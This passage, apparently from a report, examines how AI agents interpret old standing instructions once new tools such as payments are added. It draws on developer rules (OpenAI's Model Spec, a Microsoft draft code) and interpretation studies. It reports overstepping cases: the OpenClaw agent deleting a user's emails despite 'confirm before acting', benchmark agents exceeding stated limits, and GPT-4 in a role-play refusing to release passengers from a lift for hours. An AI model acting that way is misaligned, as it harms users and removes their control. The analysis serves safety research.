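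The change has been going on for some time. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic told customers who missed the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models that they might have to ask for it explicitly. Its current guide lists literal instruction following among the differences between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6.

More literal models should take fewer actions that nobody requested, which would help with the tidying-up problem. They could also apply careless phrases more strictly. An assistant that used to treat "don't bother me about anything under £500" as a mild preference might now apply it to every payment. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Sonnet 5 still overstepped in about 18% of its runs in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but they didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic based its warning on its own early testing, and developers can't tell from the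 warning how many old prompts will fail to work as intended.

### From a test inbox to a real one

In February 2026 an AI agent, OpenClaw, deleted a large part of the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote that she had told the agent to "confirm before acting". According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

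A screenshot of her messages, described by Willison (2026), shows the agent preparing to bin every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list, while she asked what it was doing.

Yue had stated the limit, and the agent may have understood it. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction, in which an agent's software condenses a long session to fit within the amount of text the model can handle. By this account, the larger inbox produced so much text that the condensed version left out her instruction. If so, no rule of interpretation would have helped, because the agent no longer had the instruction.

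The agent had the same powers over both inboxes, and only the amount of mail differed. Testing it on the small inbox couldn't reveal the fault, just as testing the traffic reward on a quiet road wouldn't have shown cars stopping on the ramp. An instruction this important shouldn't depend on the agent's memory. Yue's request required only permission to read her mail. If the agent hadn't also had permission to delete it, forgetting her instruction would have done no harm.

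### Adding tools to a fixed instruction

None of these studies keeps an instruction the same while giving the agent new tools. Zhang and colleagues come closest. Their tasks include expired instructions that still seem to apply and technical systems that have changed since they were documented, but they don't report separate violation rates for either. Yang and colleagues changed the instruction and kept the tools fixed, the reverse of the invoice assistant's situation.

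An experiment on instructions written before an agent gained new capabilities could start with 100 small-business owners. Each would use an assistant that can only draft emails, and would write a standing instruction for it. Some instructions should grant permission, some should forbid something and some should set a goal, because a narrow reading affects each kind differently. The researchers would then describe ten things a more powerful assistant might do, such as paying a £480 stationery bill or signing a three-year contract. For each one, the owner would say privately whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. The researchers would score agents against these answers instead of their own answer key. The owners would answer before seeing any agent at work, so hasty approval of an agent's action couldn't distort their answers.

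The agents would then receive exactly the same instructions under different conditions. For a routine bill, the three readings predict the following:

| Tools | What the agent learns about the instruction | Literal | Purposive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Nothing | Draft | Draft | Draft |
| Drafting and payments | It is older than the payment tool | Pay | Pay if that fits the aim | Ask |
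| Drafting and payments | It is newer than the payment tool | Pay | Pay if that fits the aim | Pay |

The important comparison is between the last two conditions. Both mention the instruction's age, so a general hint to be careful can't explain a difference between them. Another condition should leave out the age, as most instruction files do. One more should add a harmless tool, such as a spell-checker, to test whether agents stop for any new tool or only for dangerous ones.

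The main measure would be how often an agent used a new tool in a way the instruction's author had ruled out or wanted to hear about first. The researchers should also count needless questions, questions asked only after the agent had acted, and unfinished work. Otherwise an agent that asked about everything would score best. They should also record whether the agent told the author about its new ability, since an agent that carries on drafting without mentioning it gives her no reason to revise her instruction.

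The researchers would need about 200 independent runs in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% and a 20% rate of unwanted actions. Repeating a few instructions many times wouldn't be enough, because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. It would be better to have more people write instructions than to run the same ones more often.

Running every condition with both an older and a newer model would also test old prompts. Changing the model and the tools separately would distinguish the effect of how a model reads or carries out the instruction from the effect of the new ability. If agents pay the bill equally often whether the instruction is older or newer than the payment tool, putting dates in instruction files won't protect anyone, and the company that adds the tool will have to ask the owner itself.

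## What developers' written rules tell models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models how to read instructions and how far to act on them. OpenAI trains its models on these rules but says the models don't yet follow them fully. Several clauses in the version dated 27 October 2025 are relevant to old instructions. OpenAI may have changed them since, and it doesn't announce every new version with a blog post (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

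Each model must follow the version of the rules that OpenAI used to train it and ignore earlier and later versions. If the invoice assistant's maker replaces its model, the new model may therefore interpret the owner's old instruction about invoices under different rules, and she probably won't hear about the change.

### Purpose and its limits

A clause on the "letter and spirit" of instructions requires a purposive reading, in which the model considers the intent behind the words, the context, and what it knows about the user. The model should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't have to ask trivial questions.

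The same clause bars the model from ever pursuing goals on its own in ways that aren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model can suggest what to say, but it can't message the colleague itself. The limit also applies to OpenAI's own mission of benefiting humanity. A model may use that aim to interpret the *Model Spec*, but it may not pursue the aim unless someone tells it to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise treats the aim as the company's, not one for models to pursue on their own.

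"Logically dictated" is a strict test. Paying invoices doesn't follow logically from the instruction "deal with supplier invoices", since the assistant dealt with them for two years without paying any.

Another clause requires the model and the user to share an understanding of the model's scope, including which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must stop and ask. The model must stay within the agreed scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would produce a much better result, the model should say so and wait for approval. This rule is stricter than agency law, which lets an agent act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wants now.

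Within the scope, the model should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially those it can reverse without the user's help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails. The model offers to show a list of the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, but leaves the choice to the user.

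### A permission with an expiry date

OpenAI illustrates the scope clause with a business trip to London. The user asks for flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, and tells the model to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model lists its plan and adds terms the user never mentioned, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. The user can correct the whole plan in one reply.

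OpenAI suggests storing such terms in a "ScopeOfAutonomy" record, so that software can check and enforce them. It names the fields but doesn't fill them in, so the entries here are only illustrations:

| Field | London trip | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Saved travel account | Email drafts, bank payments |
| Latest time | 24 hours after approval | 90 days after approval |
| Maximum cost | $4,000 | £500 a bill, £3,000 a month |
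| Tool constraints | Hotels near Canary Wharf only | Existing suppliers only |
| Additional details | Non-stop flights preferred | Pay only bills that match an order |

Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. With a 90-day timer, the owner would have reviewed her instruction about eight times in two years.

The record also separates the tools a model has from the tools it may use. If an update adds a bank login, the assistant has a new tool, but "allowed tools" still lists only email drafts. A program can therefore enforce the old limits on the assistant's actions. This works less well when an update adds a power to a tool already on the list. If the email program gains a "pay now" button, the record does not change.

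A timer alone is an expensive way to catch upgrades. Suppose the owner renews the scope every T days, each renewal costs her £2 in attention, and one upgrade a year arrives on a random day. After the upgrade, the assistant makes one payment a day until the next renewal, which is T/2 days away on average. With the earlier 5% chance that she objects, each payment leaves her £12.40 worse off on average than a draft would. The yearly cost is

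(365 / T) × £2 + (T / 2) × £12.40

Renewal every 11 days gives the lowest possible total, about £135, while a single question on the day of the upgrade would cost £2. The record should therefore lapse whenever the assistant's capabilities change, although the *Model Spec* doesn't require this. A timer is still useful for changes that no software can detect, such as the owner falling out with a supplier.

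OpenAI adopts a clear-statement rule for some powers. A model may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify itself unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. The requirement for sub-agents matches the stricter of the two rules in agency law. Any sub-agents must also keep to the original scope and obey orders to stop. The list only gives examples of high-risk activities, but it doesn't include paying bills or signing contracts, so the ordinary scope rules probably apply to both.

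### Would the assistant pay the stationer?

The owner never filled in a record, but OpenAI accepts that a product's design can establish the scope, as when a user of a coding app chooses to have changes applied automatically. The invoice assistant's original design limited it to drafts. The update changed that design, but a scope has to be mutually understood, and the owner doesn't know about the update. The assistant should therefore ask before paying the stationer's £480 bill.

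OpenAI lists direct spending as its first example of a side effect. It also says a model that is unsure of the user's goals should minimise costs it can't undo.

Her "don't bother me" doesn't change this, because the scope clause has "root" authority, the highest level, which users can't override. Her words are still a good reason to ask her only once about all small bills, and OpenAI also wants scopes broad enough to avoid repeated confirmations.

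The answer is less clear if the software company tells the assistant that it may now pay bills. Under the scope clause, "the original user or developer" can approve a wider scope, and the software company is the developer. The requirement of mutual understanding suggests that the owner must know about the change, but the company could argue that its own approval is enough. It may have a financial reason to argue this if it earns commission on payments. OpenAI forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers on their own initiative, but that rule doesn't mention revenue for companies that build products on the models.

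The age of the owner's instruction is only weak evidence of whether it still applies. Later messages supersede earlier ones, including when a later message changes the context so that the earlier one no longer matters. The time between messages is one clue to whether the user has changed the subject, but when in doubt, the model should assume that the earlier context still applies. A software update isn't a message from the owner, so her instruction stays in force.

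Her instruction could also be cut from the conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know what the model can still see. A limit the owner stated two years ago is at particular risk, much like Summer Yue's request that her agent confirm before acting. Keeping the limit in a separate record would protect it.

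The *Model Spec* thus gives a fairly good answer for the first payment, but only if the reader combines several clauses. OpenAI could settle the matter by adding one sentence stating that a power added after the user agreed to the scope is outside that scope until the user approves it.

### When the right result is failure

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft released in September 2026, is meant to guide Microsoft's models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft has opened the draft to public consultation. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

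OpenAI's rule would usually lead to the same behaviour, since a model that can't finish within its scope has to ask for a wider one and wait. Microsoft's wording is more helpful when nobody replies, because it makes clear that leaving a task unfinished is acceptable. This addresses the failure seen in ScopeBench, where agents often broke a stated limit instead of giving up.

But a model can follow Microsoft's rule only if it recognises that it is about to break or evade another rule. If the invoice assistant interprets "deal with" to include paying, it finds no rule to work around and so no reason to fail. The rule is therefore more useful for clear prohibitions and spending limits than for old, broadly worded permissions. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used the document in training, so nobody knows how well its models would follow it.

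### Five readers and twelve instructions

OpenAI and Microsoft both write their rules in ordinary language, which models may interpret differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* measured how much models disagree. The researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They then asked five open models whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied with each rule.

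In a first test on 1,000 conversations, 20 of the 56 rules had at least one model that disagreed with the others more than half the time. The researchers then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. They also gave the models 12 instructions for interpreting a rule, one at a time. A "narrow" instruction told the models to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at the purpose, while a "broad" one told them to serve the purpose, even if that meant departing from the text. The researchers adapted the other ten from legal canons. One of these, the "omitted case" canon, is the closest of the 12 to a conservative reading because it treats anything a rule doesn't state or reasonably imply as outside the rule.

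The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share P(y) of the models gives the answer y, the entropy is

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With five models answering yes or no, H is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. These are the averages for the five rules:

| What the rule requires of an answer | No guidance | Narrow | Broad | Omitted case | Lowest of the 12 |
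|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

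Guidance usually reduced disagreement, but no single instruction worked best for every rule. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of guidance because it shows the best of 12 results, chosen after the results were known. For the rule on human control, the broad and omitted-case instructions slightly increased disagreement, but the increases were within the margin of error. For the rule on humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 instructions disrupted existing agreement more than they resolved disagreement, on a measure that compares the two directly.

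Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average. If newer models do the same with permissions, the invoice assistant is more likely to decide that "deal with" includes paying. But the study tested rules about what an answer should contain. Reading such rules broadly often makes a model more careful, while reading a permission to spend money broadly makes it less careful.

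### Rewriting a rule until everyone agrees

The researchers also tried changing the rules. They had one model read each rule under all 12 instructions, which gave them 12 simulated readers. A smaller model then rewrote the rule to make the readers agree more often. In one method, it proposed ten versions at a time, and the researchers kept the one with the least disagreement and repeated the process. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original wording.

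For the five rules chosen for this test, the best revisions reduced disagreement to nearly zero. Disagreement over the rule on torture and slavery fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when "must discourage and oppose" became "must not promote or condone". Most of the seven people who reviewed this revision thought it largely kept the original meaning. But a response that does nothing to oppose torture, such as a soup recipe, satisfies the new rule and arguably not the old one. Two other revisions similarly turned a duty to respect people's rights into a ban on violating them. The readers may agree more partly because the new rules require less.

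Without the reward for staying close, the method could go much further wrong. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" that teaches positive behaviour. Readers can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but this requirement has very little to do with the original rule.

Agreement is therefore poor evidence that a reading is right, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent. Readers would have almost no disagreement about "Pay every supplier invoice under £500 on the day it arrives", yet all of them would pay the cleaner twice. Agreement among independent readers is somewhat better evidence, but these 12 were copies of one model. Even five different models may share a mistake if they learned from similar text. To find out whether a revised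 instruction is correct, someone has to ask the owner what she wants in particular cases.

An assistant has good reason to ask its owner when several models disagree about whether an instruction covers a new capability. Even if they all agree, the assistant still needs some evidence of the owner's wishes before it spends her money.

### Training on reasons

A developer can also teach a model why its rules exist, hoping it will apply them sensibly in situations the rules don't mention. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. After they trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and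 why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits.

This suggests that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples do, which matters when nobody yet knows what an assistant will be able to do next. Examples about drafting emails may teach it little about payments, while an explanation of why people want control over their money applies to both. But the experiments measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, and a model that does well on them could still misjudge what an old instruction covers. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

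### Following the spirit with more power

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that models need to follow the spirit of their rules but thinks that this has bad implications as they become more capable. That piece discusses the February 2025 version of the spec, but the October version also tells models to follow the spirit of instructions. A model that misunderstands a rule's purpose can do limited damage if it can only write text, but if it can move money or operate machinery, it can act on the misunderstanding before anyone corrects it.

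*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* reprints a 2024 conversation with GPT-4 that shows how this could happen. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, so when a couple wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 closed the doors and kept the lift where it was. After 16 imaginary hours, the couple had tried to force the doors and one of them was crying, but GPT-4 still refused to let them out.

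GPT-4 correctly identified the law's purpose as protecting people, but it had no rule about how far a lift operator may go to protect them. OpenAI's scope clause provides one. A lift operator's job is to take passengers where they ask to go, and detaining them is outside that job even if the operator thinks it is best for them. The model could have warned the couple about the lockdown and then taken them to the lobby. The clause answers Mowshowitz's objection well, because a more capable model can use its better understanding of purpose to give better advice without gaining any more power to act.

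The reply is weaker when the model has to interpret the scope as well. A more capable model can argue more convincingly that "deal with" always included making a payment. OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling models not to let lower-ranking content, including their own earlier messages, influence how they interpret higher-ranking principles. That should help against a user who offers a clever argument, but a model still has to do some reasoning of its own to apply any principle.

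Limits that other software enforces don't depend on the model's reasoning, but a £500 limit at the bank wouldn't stop the assistant from signing the three-year software contract, because each monthly bill is under the limit. To prevent that, the software company has to withhold the power to sign until the owner grants it.
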